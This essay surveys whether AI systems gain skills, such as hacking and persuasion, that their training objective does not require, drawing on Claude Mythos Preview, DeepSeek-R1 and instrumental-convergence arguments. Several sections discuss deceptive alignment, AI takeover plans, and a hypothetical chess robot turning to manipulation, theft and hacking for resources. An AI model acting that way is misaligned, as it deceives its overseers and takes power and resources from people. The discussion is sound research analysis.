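# Do AI systems learn skills that their objective does not require?

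## What it means for a skill to lie outside an objective

Modern AI systems get most of their abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts a neural network (a very large set of numbers that turn an input into an output) until the network does well on some measure. That measure is the training objective. It might be the error in predicting text, which training lowers, or the reward for a correct answer, which training raises. A skill is the ability to do a kind of task reliably, whether or not anyone asks the system to use it. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems learn skills that their objective does not require, partly because people use the word "require" in several ways.

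A system trained only to write software might also learn to persuade people or break into computers. Something close to the second case came up in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding security flaws and writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break into a computer. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, also found an improvement over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Yet Anthropic's staff wrote that they "did not explicitly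 train" the model to do this. They attributed the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's plan for using the model in defence, gives much the same explanation.

Mythos Preview is not a software-only system. The word "explicitly" leaves many possibilities open, and working out how many requires a little background on training.

### How a network comes to have a skill

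Nearly all of today's training rests on gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the network's numbers slightly in the direction that improves the objective. If θ stands for all the numbers and L(θ) for the error on the current batch of training examples, one step is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to each number and η is a small step size. The rule has no term for what might come in useful later. Other skills can still move, though. If S(θ) measures how well the network does some task outside the batch, one step changes S by about −η∇S·∇L. So a step that lowers the error raises S when the two tasks draw on the same numbers in the same way, lowers S when they pull those numbers in opposite directions, and leaves S roughly alone when they have nothing in common.

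Language models first go through pretraining, a broad stage in which they learn to predict text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that developers pretrain models because good prediction requires other abilities, not because they ultimately want text predictors. A network needs the method for long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and the rules of chess to continue many different chess games. Another of their examples is a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. Predicting a plausible next sentence requires some model of what each of them believes and wants, which is also a good part of what a persuader needs.

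Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The system makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be an ordinary computer program. In the procedure that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the model answers a set of prompts, a fixed function checks whether each answer is correct, and the result becomes the reward. Where no such check exists, developers can use human ratings or a reward model, a second network that learns to imitate those ratings.

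"Trained only to write software" can therefore describe two different systems: one trained on nothing but code, and one trained first on an enormous amount of ordinary text, with only its reinforcement learning about code. People who argue about what a coding system would learn often have the code-only system in mind, but the coding agents that companies sell are trained on much more than code.

### Who could decide against a skill

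When said of an AI, "It would not bother to learn that" can mean at least three things, because "it" could refer to the training process, the trained system or the developer.

Training works by selection, so a skill grows because training rewarded its effects, without anyone or anything planning for it. To say that training a model to code "would not bother" with persuasion can only mean that the steps towards better code were not also steps towards better persuasion, or that any such steps were too weak and too rare to add up. Intuition is a poor guide to whether this is true, even for neighbouring skills. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for cybersecurity, compared related models on hacking contests to see what additional coding-oriented training had done. The effect ranged from substantial degradation to clear improvement, depending on whether the training data taught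 the kind of security reasoning that the contests require.

The trained system, however, may plan. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, count a system as planning towards goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. A goal in this sense is an outcome the system acts to bring about, and it can differ from the training objective. They give a toy example from Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded agents for opening boxes, each of which required one key. During training there were more boxes than keys. When the researchers tested the agents with more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys, most of which no longer opened anything. Someone who assumed the agents were pursuing the training objective of opening boxes would have been wrong.

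A planner "would not bother" to learn a skill if it expects the skill to be worth less than the effort of getting it. In deliberate acquisition, by contrast, a system chooses to gain a skill because it expects the skill to be useful. To do this, the system also needs some part of itself that can still change. *PRECEPT* (2026), a study of coding agents that improve with experience, splits an agent into a fixed part and a part that learning may alter, such as its memories, stored skills, instructions, the scaffold code that runs the model, or the model's weights. A system with no influence over any of these could conclude that hacking would be very useful without getting any better at it.

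Finally, developers choose the data and the tasks, so they can plan ahead and pay to train the skills they want. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) presented a coding agent that was also the first model the company had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. That training explains why the model is good at security, without any theory of emergent skills. More generally, it seems unsafe to assume that a commercial developer won't bother to train a skill, since customers who want working code also want security reviews, spreadsheets and slide decks. OpenAI says the model began with a focus on coding and became the basis for a general computer agent. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, it scored 64.7%, against 38.2% for the previous Codex model. OpenAI's staff also used early versions of the model to debug its own training. I would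 count this as the developer's decision rather than the system choosing its own skills, because the staff set the tasks.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these parties is responsible for a skill. The essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came mostly from direct reinforcement learning on attack and defence, but this is a hypothesis, and Anthropic's staff are better placed to know. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to, because a developer who rewards a model for fixing security bugs gives it practice in much of what an attacker does, even if nobody set out to train an attacker.

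OpenAI's figures give some independent support to the idea that the skill can develop substantially without direct training. GPT‑5.2‑Codex scored 67.4% on the company's hacking challenges, and its successor, which OpenAI trained to identify vulnerabilities, scored 77.6%. In *GPT‑5.2‑Codex*, its announcement of the earlier model, OpenAI said it had added safeguards because of the model's increased cyber capabilities. Most of the measured ability preceded the direct training, though OpenAI's wording does not rule out that earlier models had met security problems among their other tasks.

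### Untouched, unnamed and unintended skills

"Outside the objective" has its own ambiguity, and it helps to have a separate word for each meaning.

A skill is *untouched* if no training example called for it and no reward depended on it. For the code-only system, with automatic tests as the only reward, talking a reluctant person into something is close to untouched, though not entirely, since programmers do argue with one another in comments. A system may still have an untouched skill, because improvement on one task can carry over to another, which researchers call transfer. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that a reward model trained only on code was better than an existing one at judging code, and also at judging answers in chat (83.0 against 80.6) and mathematics (79.9 against 75.0). These gains are modest and are in judging answers rather than producing them, but they fit with the earlier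 work that *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes, in which training on code improved reasoning on tasks unrelated to programming.

An *unnamed* skill is one that the objective does not mention but that helps with what it rewards. The best-known example is from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reward covered only whether the answer was correct, which was checked for code by running it, and whether it had the right format. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how the model's answers grew longer and better during training. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers reported that self-verification and reflection, which the reward did not cover, "appeared to emerge organically".

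Much of the break-in skill looks unnamed in this sense. To repair a flaw properly a system has to work out which input would trigger it, and an attacker needs to know that too. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's gains in patching and in exploiting to the same improvements. The two do not move in lockstep, however: only a month earlier Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. And a small change to the objective can move the line. *PRECEPT* scores a program c on a task x as

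j(c) = f(c) · s(c)

where f is 1 if the program passes the functional tests and s is 1 if it passes the security tests (otherwise each is 0). The product matters because a program that rejects every input would pass the security tests while being useless. A developer who rewards f alone leaves secure programming unnamed at best. Once s is in the formula, security is part of the job, and knowing how attacks work becomes useful for reward.

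Whether persuasion lies outside an objective depends on who or what gives the reward. Persuasion can't change the result of an automatic test, but it can influence human raters. Ngo and colleagues imagine rewarding a system for developing widely used applications, and suggest that it might gain more reward by making interfaces addictive or biasing the feedback that users give. Ordinary web design provides a much milder example. When OpenAI asked GPT‑5.3‑Codex for a landing page, the model included some salesmanship in the software work by displaying the yearly price as a discounted monthly one and adding a rotating set of three customer testimonials.

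Other skills are *unintended*, meaning that the developer never had them in mind but they are present in the data. Ordinary text contains sales copy, political speeches, accounts of confidence tricks and technical write-ups of old security holes. All of this falls within the pretraining objective, since predicting it well lowers the error just as predicting a cookery book does, but outside what the developer intended. In the system that is trained on a wide range of text before it is trained to code, persuasion and hacking both start as unintended skills.

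The classification of a skill can change on closer inspection, as DeepSeek's example shows. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model before reinforcement learning, already produced a fair amount of self-reflection when given 500 mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning made the behaviour more frequent. The standard example of an unnamed skill was therefore partly an unintended one that training then amplified. The paper also found that answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate, which makes it less certain that the behaviour helps the model earn reward.

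For the software system, my rough sorting would be this:

| Skill | Sees only code; automatic tests give the reward | Reads widely first; user ratings form part of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw that an attacker could use | Unnamed, or named if the tests cover security | Unintended at first, then unnamed or named |
| Carrying out a whole break-in on a live network | Mostly untouched | Unintended: the text describes it, but coding tasks give little practice |
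| Writing a web page that sells | Mostly untouched | Unintended at first, then unnamed |
| Talking a reluctant person round | Close to untouched | Unintended at first, then unnamed if it raises ratings |

### Where the three views part

One view holds that an AI system will not learn skills that its objective does not require, because learning takes effort. For example, a system rewarded for working code would learn to program but not to persuade.

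A second view is that greater capability helps with almost any goal. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the claim that the same intermediate steps are useful for many different goals. On this view, an AI system with goals of its own has a reason to become persuasive or good at hacking even if nobody rewards either skill.

On the third view, AI systems learn extra skills as by-products of general training, even without an incentive to learn them. The software system would learn to hack because hacking overlaps with programming, and it would learn to persuade from the text it was trained on.

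These views are partly about different things. The by-product view is about selection during training, while the instrumental view is about a system that plans and deliberately acquires skills. The argument that extra skills are not worth the trouble of learning applies to both, but I suspect some of its appeal comes from confusing the two, since gradient descent does not weigh up whether a skill is worth learning the way a person does. One view could be true of a system during training and another once it is in use.

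People still disagree about when a skill is worth learning, and for which systems, since the same skill can take a lot of training to learn from scratch but very little once a system has other skills. They also disagree about whether theorems on power-seeking, which are about ideal planners, apply to how trained networks learn skills. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* raises a version of this doubt, arguing that the danger cannot lie in the task alone, because predicting what a planner will do requires an assumption about how it chooses among possible plans. A third disagreement is about what networks do and don't learn from training on a narrow task.

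The remaining disagreement is about what AI agents have been observed to do. If new skills are mainly by-products of training, they should already be present when training ends, whether or not the system sought them. If the instrumental view is right, capable agents should sometimes pursue new abilities during their work without being asked. If the argument from cost is right, they should rarely do this, and skills the objective does not touch should mostly stay missing.

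## The view that systems do not learn what they do not need

A network's parameters start as random numbers, and hardly any setting of them would let the network persuade a reluctant customer. Something has to move them towards a setting that does. If a system learns only from code and automatic tests, it is hard to find anything in its training that would do this.

The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* states the general idea that an agent does not need to learn features of its environment that are irrelevant to its reward. Most people who defend the idea came to it while arguing about whether advanced AI could take control away from humanity, so their examples are often more dramatic than a coding system that lacks sales skills.

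### What the training signal leaves alone

Suppose that one of the network's numbers, w, affects the output only when someone asks for a sales pitch, and that no training example includes such a request. Changing w then has no effect on the network's answers in training, so the slope of the error with respect to w is zero, and gradient descent leaves w at its random starting value. If the same is true of all the numbers that a sales skill would need, the skill never develops.

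A zero slope is a reason to doubt that a network will learn a new skill, but not a reason to expect it to lose one it already has. Suppose a model learned to write sales pitches from ordinary text and its developers then train it only on code. Gradient descent will not change any parameter that affects only sales pitches.

Weight decay can remove an old one. This is a common addition to gradient descent that pulls every number slightly towards zero at each step:

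w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is again the step size, or learning rate, and λ is the strength of the decay. When the slope is zero, the last term is zero too, so with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, each step multiplies w by 0.9999. About 37% of w is left after 10,000 steps, and less than 1% after 50,000. The skill may fade faster, because a signal usually passes through several layers and each layer multiplies it by its own numbers. Three layers that have each shrunk to 37% would pass on about 5% of the original signal, although many networks rescale signals between layers, which can undo some of this.

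The result depends heavily on the learning rate. Developers often use a much lower rate to adapt a finished model, say 0.00001, at which 1,000 steps with the same decay would shrink w by only 0.1 per cent. Weight decay could therefore remove useless remnants of earlier learning over a long first stage of training, but barely affect what a model learned from text before its developers adapted it to write code.

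The calculation also assumes that these numbers serve no other purpose. If w also helps with writing code comments, shrinking it makes the comments worse, so the slope is no longer zero. w then stops changing where the two pressures balance, at ∂L/∂w = −λw, and some of the sales skill may survive because writing comments uses the same numbers. Only experiments can show how often the numbers behind an unused skill have no other use.

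In an essay arguing that AI will be easy to control, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose say that training reuses unneeded circuitry, rather than relying on it to decay. If an AI were secretly planning to kill its developers, they write, gradient descent would make it less likely to do so, because the circuitry behind the plot could be "dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance". This claim is stronger than the view that training does not add unneeded abilities, because it implies that training also removes them. But gradient descent can reuse only circuitry that is active enough during training for a small change to affect the output. A circuit that never switches on has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent cannot reuse it.

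Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objects that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain doesn't necessarily overwrite it. He suspects that the brain's method of editing desires is much cruder than gradient descent. His example concerns a desire rather than a skill, though, and people do lose languages they stop speaking. Byrnes also grants that many of Pope and Belrose's optimistic claims would be plausible for AI trained the way today's language models are.

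His main concern is a different kind of AI, one whose weights keep changing while it works, as a brain's connections do. Belrose has replied that the argument requires only an optimiser that acts directly on the network, even if the network is unlike a language model. That may be right about hidden plots, but continual learning matters for skills because the system's work becomes part of its training data. A coding system that spent a week on sales calls would in effect be training on them, whatever its developers first rewarded.

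Some people can accept all of this about idle numbers and still expect powerful AI to be dangerous. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) base their argument on what hard tasks require, such as overcoming novel and diverse obstacles in scientific research. Their argument does not assume that training gives a system skills that its objective does not require.

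### Learning and doing as separate jobs

People learn on the job whether or not anyone wants them to, but an AI system need not, because its developers can decide when its parameters change. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) based his picture of advanced AI on this difference. He described a large collection of systems that each perform some task for people, including the task of developing new services, and called it comprehensive AI services. He thought that people had been too quick to imagine a highly capable AI as a single mind with goals.

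Drexler argues that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate competence, which is being able to do something, with learning, which is becoming able to do it. Engineers can separate the two. A company might train a translation system, fix its parameters and run a million copies, none of which gets better at translating or anything else. If customers then want a system that reviews contracts, a separate development process can produce one without involving the translation system. The collection of systems can therefore keep gaining skills without the translation system having a goal of acquiring them.

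Separating learning from doing would fairly directly stop a system from deliberately acquiring skills, but only if nothing else about the system can change. An agent with a fixed network can still improve through its memories, stored skills or scaffold code. Developers also have to choose this separation, and customers may well prefer an assistant that remembers what it worked out last week.

Drexler also argues that strong outside pressure can limit what a system is able to do. If developers want a translation service to be cheap and fast as well as accurate, any computation that doesn't help with translation adds expense and delay. Outside tools can have a similar effect, since a system that can call a calculator gains little from learning long division. He still allows for services with broad knowledge, because translation systems learn from open-ended collections of text and knowing more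 about the world can improve their translations. A system that translates novels, for example, would have to handle characters who are liars, salesmen and generals. His claim is therefore mostly about what a system works on and only partly about what it is able to do, so it supports the argument from need less straightforwardly than it first appears to.

He likewise accepts instrumental convergence for a wide range of goals, but not for all of them. Someone who wants a document translated by noon has no use for a ten-year plan to improve the world's translators, and neither does a system whose goal is limited in time and resources.

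Large language models came soon after the report, and he later reviewed how well it had held up. He found that the separation between learning and competence had, if anything, become clearer, since a network can learn a great deal from text without ever acting. But he had expected separate systems to provide separate services, and a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He conceded that this significantly weakened, but did not destroy, his argument that a single system with such broad abilities would be too complicated to be worth building. Focused services still exist, but they are often provided by general models that developers have adapted to particular jobs with further training and instructions.

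A coding system that does not learn after deployment will not become more persuasive by writing software. But it may already be persuasive if its developers started from a general model because that was cheaper than training a coding model from scratch.

### Specialists and their blind spots

Developers might still prefer a narrow system if breadth made it worse at its job. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that it generally does. Any real system has limited computation and network capacity, so each task's share shrinks as tasks are added, approaching zero if the number of tasks is unlimited. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every problem. Tasks can also compete for network capacity, so that training on one makes the system worse at another,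 which researchers call negative transfer.

Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. They doubt that an AI that also folded laundry could predict these structures as well as a protein specialist, unless it in effect contained one. Some large models do work roughly this way, sending each query to a subset of their parameters that suits the task.

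The theorem's relevance to persuasion and hacking is less clear. It covers every possible problem, nearly all of which interest no one, while the skills in dispute are a small and closely related group. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. A model with specialised parts for many different tasks also has many different skills. The argument is good against an AI that can do literally anything, but it does not rule out one that can both code and sell.

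*orthogonality is expensive* treats this as a matter of degree, which seems more useful. It describes a curve of the best available trade-offs between doing a particular job well and being able to do many jobs, with different designs at different points along it. It calls full generality "prohibitively expensive", but says the future of AI depends on how steep the curve is. Developers will build specialists if a little more breadth greatly reduces performance, but they have little reason to keep extra skills out if the reduction is tiny.

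The second half of the *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* paper makes it harder to use the first half as support for this view. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to build a system that can learn to surpass people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, not by how many it has. This fits the view that systems lack skills they have never needed. But a system that is very good at learning could start a job with no skill at persuasion and be very persuasive by the end of the week. The faster a system learns, the weaker the argument that a skill would not be worth the effort of learning.

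The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, applies the argument to mistakes. Every person has mental flaws and every complicated program has bugs, so titotal expects the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks. Developers will find and fix the faults that spoil its main work, but they have much less reason to find the others. Similarly, Bobby Fischer's belief in wild conspiracy theories did no harm to his chess.

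In the discussion of *the first agi will be a buggy mess*, titotal applies this view to an AI that makes paperclips. Titotal says nobody will "debug the geopolitical abilities" of such a system, so it would probably bungle an attempt to take over the world. Many of the steps involved have no good training data, since there is no collection of examples of running a secret worldwide conspiracy. Reading about a skill may not be enough either. An AI that had read every manual on backflips would still be unlikely to land one on its first try in a robot body.

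One objection is that ordinary commercial work already provides much of the missing practice. Companies will want AI that can plan strategy, get people to do things, protect computer systems, develop technology and run large organisations. Together, these skills overlap with taking power far more than chess overlaps with sensible political opinions. A defender of titotal's side answered that people also train in all of these areas, yet nobody is among the best in every one, and that the same would probably be true of AI. The critic thought this comparison was misleading because a person tends to improve in a few areas at a time, whereas GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything. The defender replied that a child also gets better at everything between ten and twenty, and specialises afterwards.

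The two were closer by the end. The defender agreed that an unspecialised AI might eventually surpass the best human specialists, and doubted only that one AI could be ahead of all people and all other AIs at everything that matters. That doubt is about competition, and could be right even if every leading system were a skilled persuader and hacker. Mythos Preview is also evidence against large gaps in at least one area on the critic's list, hacking, because Anthropic reported that the model gained this ability without explicit training.

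In the *buggy mess* discussion, titotal concedes that an AI developed over a huge number of different domains would be far more likely to succeed at a takeover than one trained for a specific purpose, such as solving mathematics problems. It would still have gaps in its abilities, but fewer of them. Another participant argues that developers don't need to fill these gaps, because a system with general intelligence should be able to find books and teach itself new subjects, as educated people do. A patient AI might also know that it couldn't do a backflip, and either choose a plan without one or get someone to train it.

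These replies depend on an AI knowing its own weaknesses and being able to do something about them, and a high test score guarantees neither. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, warns against assuming that a system that excels at one type of task has broad abilities beyond it. It also warns that a very capable system may fail at tasks that look easy, and that these failures alone do not show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. An absurd blunder by a coding model in one negotiation would therefore be weak evidence about how it would do in its next negotiation.

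### Imitation without a schemer

An imitation learner predicts what a person would do in a situation and then does it. A language model that has only been pretrained is roughly this kind of system, at least for writing, and a good one should be about as good at selling and hacking as the people it imitates. Writers disagree about whether an imitator would also learn abilities that none of its human examples require. Several have suggested that an advanced imitator might contain a "subagent", a part with its own aims that would behave well during training and later seize control.

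In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments of this sort. One, which they trace to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a very good predictor has to choose what to think about, so it contains a part that directs its attention towards making accurate predictions. On this argument, that part would try to gain control over humanity's resources, because such control would help with nearly any goal, including accurate prediction.

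To plan, such a part needs some model of what its choices do, and Cohen and Hutter consider two. In the simpler model, its choices affect only the computation that leads to the next prediction. In the more complicated one, they also affect a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. The simpler model already accounts for every effect the part has observed, and it covers everything that matters for the part's goal, which is over once the prediction comes out. Since the part exists only because it helps the network to predict, modelling anything later "would be a waste of effort". The part could model the world in detail, as it must to predict people well, without modelling its own ability to act on the world.

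Another of the six arguments is that a network that can imitate a person who plans must contain something that can plan, which might find that taking control is the best way to reach any goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that this planning is the human kind, which they describe as "a bit lazy" but fairly good. Imitating people gives a network no obvious reason to develop unlimited planning. Working out which emails would get a factory built is also different from sending them.

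They spend longest on deceptive alignment, the idea that a subagent might imitate people well during training to keep its parameters from changing, then pursue its real aims once in use. They take the idea from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, but note that the paper was about reinforcement learning and that they are answering an adapted version. They say a network of this kind has to contain machinery that works out what a person would do. The subagent's only useful job during training is then to approve the result, which requires no intelligence. They argue that gradient descent would do better to use the subagent's parameters to improve predictions, for instance by spotting exceptions, and would leave a permanent "yes" in its place.

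If the subagent changed the output to protect itself, the predictions would get worse and bring on the corrections it was trying to avoid. In practice it can only keep approving the output, so it cannot steer the corrections, which affect a very large number of parameters at once.

The subagent might share its numbers with the imitating machinery, in which case gradient descent couldn't simply reassign them. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist in a recording. If its developers stop training it on recordings but continue with pictures, Cohen and Hutter expect it to get worse at naming artists as the shared numbers adapt to pictures. This argument goes further than the calculation with weight decay, where only numbers with no other use faded. But it is a thought experiment, and how much the network would forget must depend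 on how much the two tasks conflict.

They say this part of the case is not a "knockdown argument" because it depends on the design of the network, and designs that use the same numbers at several points complicate it. The argument also assumes that the subagent adds nothing to accuracy. If some of the subagent's planning helped the network predict people who plan, training would tend to keep that planning.

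Cohen and Hutter do not extend their reassurance to reinforcement learning agents and similar systems that plan over the long term. Developers train these systems to be as competent as possible rather than as humanlike as possible, and Cohen and Hutter think regulators will need to restrict them. Today's coding agents fit partly into both categories, since their training combines imitation with reinforcement learning.

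## The view that almost any goal gives a reason to gain capabilities

A system that plans ahead can value an ability it has never had, because it can work out how it would use that ability. People who expect AI systems to seek new abilities mostly have such planners in mind. They can therefore accept that training does not develop skills the objective doesn't require, and still expect the trained system to try to acquire them.

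### The chess robot

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have drives to understand and improve themselves. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be there "unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro assumes a system that has goals, looks ahead to the consequences of its actions, and does whatever it believes is most likely to meet those goals. Such a system can change its own software or hardware. Some changes would ruin it, but a good one improves everything it does afterwards, so he expects the system to be highly motivated to find the good ones. To find them, it needs to know how it works, so it also has a reason to study itself. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, he says the same about changes that make a system learn faster.

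His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he points out that the robot only has to improve its search algorithm once to benefit for the rest of its working life, so it should do this early. Spending a week on the algorithm is well worth it if the robot has ten thousand games left to play, but not if it has only one.

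A chess robot would also have reason to learn skills unrelated to chess, because they could help it get resources. It would play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors. People own most of the computers and money, and Omohundro expects a system in this position to consider trade, manipulation and theft, including breaking into computers. Persuasion and hacking would be useful for getting these resources, whatever the robot's goal.

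Omohundro also gives a rule that limits how much of this the robot should do. A rational system divides its resources so that a little more of them would add equally to its goal wherever they went. If V is the expected number of wins and x₁ and x₂ are the hours spent on two skills, the best division satisfies

∂V/∂x₁ = ∂V/∂x₂

The robot would study persuasion only while another hour of it added as many expected wins as another hour on chess openings. If even the first hour would add fewer, it should not study persuasion at all. The argument therefore gives the robot a reason to consider any skill, but not to learn them all.

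Planning could still take a system further than training would. In the talk, Omohundro observes that markets and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses some competitor is already exploiting. A system that examines its own design can also look for weaknesses nobody has exploited yet. Gradient descent is like the market because it corrects only the errors that come up in training.

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, disputes that Omohundro's picture applies to the kind of AI people already have. An ordinary chess program looks ahead only through sequences of legal moves. Buying a book and breaking into a computer are not legal moves, so more search would not lead the program to either. Omohundro's robot, unlike the chess program, has to be able to make plans about itself and its surroundings.

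*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) contains his shortest version of the argument. If a system aims to play good chess and could play better by improving its algorithms, it should try to improve them. He says the same logic applies to companies, insect hives and bacteria. But bacteria don't plan, so for them "should" can only mean that selection favours those that behave this way.

### Bostrom's version

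In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for many different final goals and in many different circumstances. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values.

An agent may not pursue something that would help it. Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to do so, because it is more likely to notice what would help. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

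He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns, and doing so helps with nearly anything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An AI could similarly learn to negotiate because it helps with other goals, without being curious about negotiation or enjoying it.

One of Bostrom's convergent aims is cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, and for similar reasons agents will tend to value information. Decision theorists measure the value of information as the difference between the best result an agent can expect with it and without it:

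value = E[max over a of E(U | a, information)] − max over a of E(U | a)

Here a is an action, U is how well the outcome meets the goal, and E is the expected value. Suppose an agent has one chance to repair a program and must choose between two repairs that are equally likely to be right. If the error log shows which one is right, reading it raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, so the log is worth 0.5. If the agent would choose the same repair whatever the log contained, the log is worth nothing. In this idealised model, information never has negative value, but much of it has zero value.

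Another convergent aim is technological perfection, which in its simplest form means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. An agent that has to build things could benefit from better engineering, and a software agent could benefit from algorithms that let it think faster on the same hardware. For a software agent, this aim overlaps with improving its own thinking, since a faster planning algorithm serves both.

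Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that can rely on expert advice or one that would need too many resources to learn. He is most confident that an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly if it had fairly unbounded goals and were in a position to become the first superintelligence, because it could gain control over the future.

### General ability and particular skills

It is a long way from "better reasoning helps with nearly everything" to "nearly every AI would learn to persuade". Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference site that covers AI alignment, offers a test for claims of this kind. For a goal k, let the best policy be

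π_k = argmax over π of E[U_k | π]

which is the policy with the highest expected success at that goal. A class of strategies X is convergent if the best policy falls inside X for most goals. The article suggests 90% as an arbitrary threshold, counted over goals that a short computer program could specify. It leaves the count to intuition, so this is a way of stating the claim precisely and not a theorem.

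Under this definition, a strategy has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket would get someone to San Francisco, but it doesn't qualify if a $400 ticket would too. Arbital's article applies the same reasoning to resources. Most goals probably call for acquiring some, but far fewer call for mining them with pickaxes, because the more specific a strategy is, the more likely it is that a better one exists.

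Skills should work the same way. An agent that needs access to a database could talk an administrator into granting it, break in, or find the same data in public. Each route uses a different skill, and the argument gives no reason to expect one over another until the details are known. It therefore gives much more support to the prediction that agents will value planning, research and learning than to the prediction that they will learn to hack. The case for persuasion may be stronger than for most specific skills, because people control much of what an agent might need.

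### With or without understanding

An outside observer can use convergence to identify what would be useful to a system. Arbital's article suggests that, to act on this, the system has to understand something like "I am a cognitive program" and that it achieves more of its goals when it has more computing resources. To seek skills for the same reason, it would have to know that its results depend on its abilities and that those abilities can change. In 2016, the article judged that existing machine learning was well short of this kind of understanding. Current language models can explain that they are programs with particular strengths and weaknesses, though this is easier than using that knowledge to plan.

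The article also describes a route that needs no such understanding. Suppose programmers give a system more computing power and it starts to do better. Training then reinforces the behaviour that led up to the improvement, and the system repeats it. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the network's numbers by

θ ← θ + ηR∇log π(a)

where a is what the system did, π(a) is the probability that it would do it, R is the reward and η is again the step size. A high reward makes the behaviour more likely whatever the system's reason for it, and even if it had no reason.

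For example, a coding agent might sometimes write a few practice programs before using an unfamiliar library. If its attempts pass their tests more often when it practises first, training will make practice more common, and eventually the agent may practise whenever it meets a new library. It would then seem to value learning, even though it need not represent that practice makes it more capable. However, the reward has to come in time, so practice that only helps with a separately scored task next month gets no credit under this formula.

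The two routes should also produce different behaviour once learning stops being useful, because a planner would stop learning but a reinforced habit might persist. Human curiosity is a good example of such a habit. Arbital's article notes that evolution gave people a separate drive to find things out, rather than making them value information only as a means to having descendants. People with this drive learn dead languages and memorise railway timetables even when doing so doesn't help them have descendants.

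### Tasks that nobody can train for in advance

Barnett and Gillen start from the work that people will want AI to do, mainly what they call hard tasks, which are projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. There are vastly more ways to fail at a hard task than to succeed. People can describe the outcome they want but not the steps, the work includes things the system was not trained to do, and it takes a wide range of skills. Following a cake recipe isn't hard in this sense. Being told only to make a cake is a little closer, because the cook has to work out the steps.

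A system would lack some of the facts it needs. It might not know a physical constant or have read the manual for a particular machine, and some of the facts will still be undiscovered. It would also lack skills. A system that never saw any French in training can't write French, and the same goes for differential calculus. Barnett and Gillen write that such skills won't be in the network at first because training "will not have had any reason to build them". Other people start from the same premise and expect AI systems to stay narrow, but Barnett and Gillen conclude that the system will have to learn the skills later, while it works.

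Their best-known example is the Monte Carlo method, which they say scientists invented during the Manhattan Project to handle complicated integrals. The method replaces an exact calculation with random sampling. To integrate a function f over a region of volume V, one picks N random points x₁, …, x_N in the region and takes

∫f ≈ (V/N) · Σ f(xᵢ)

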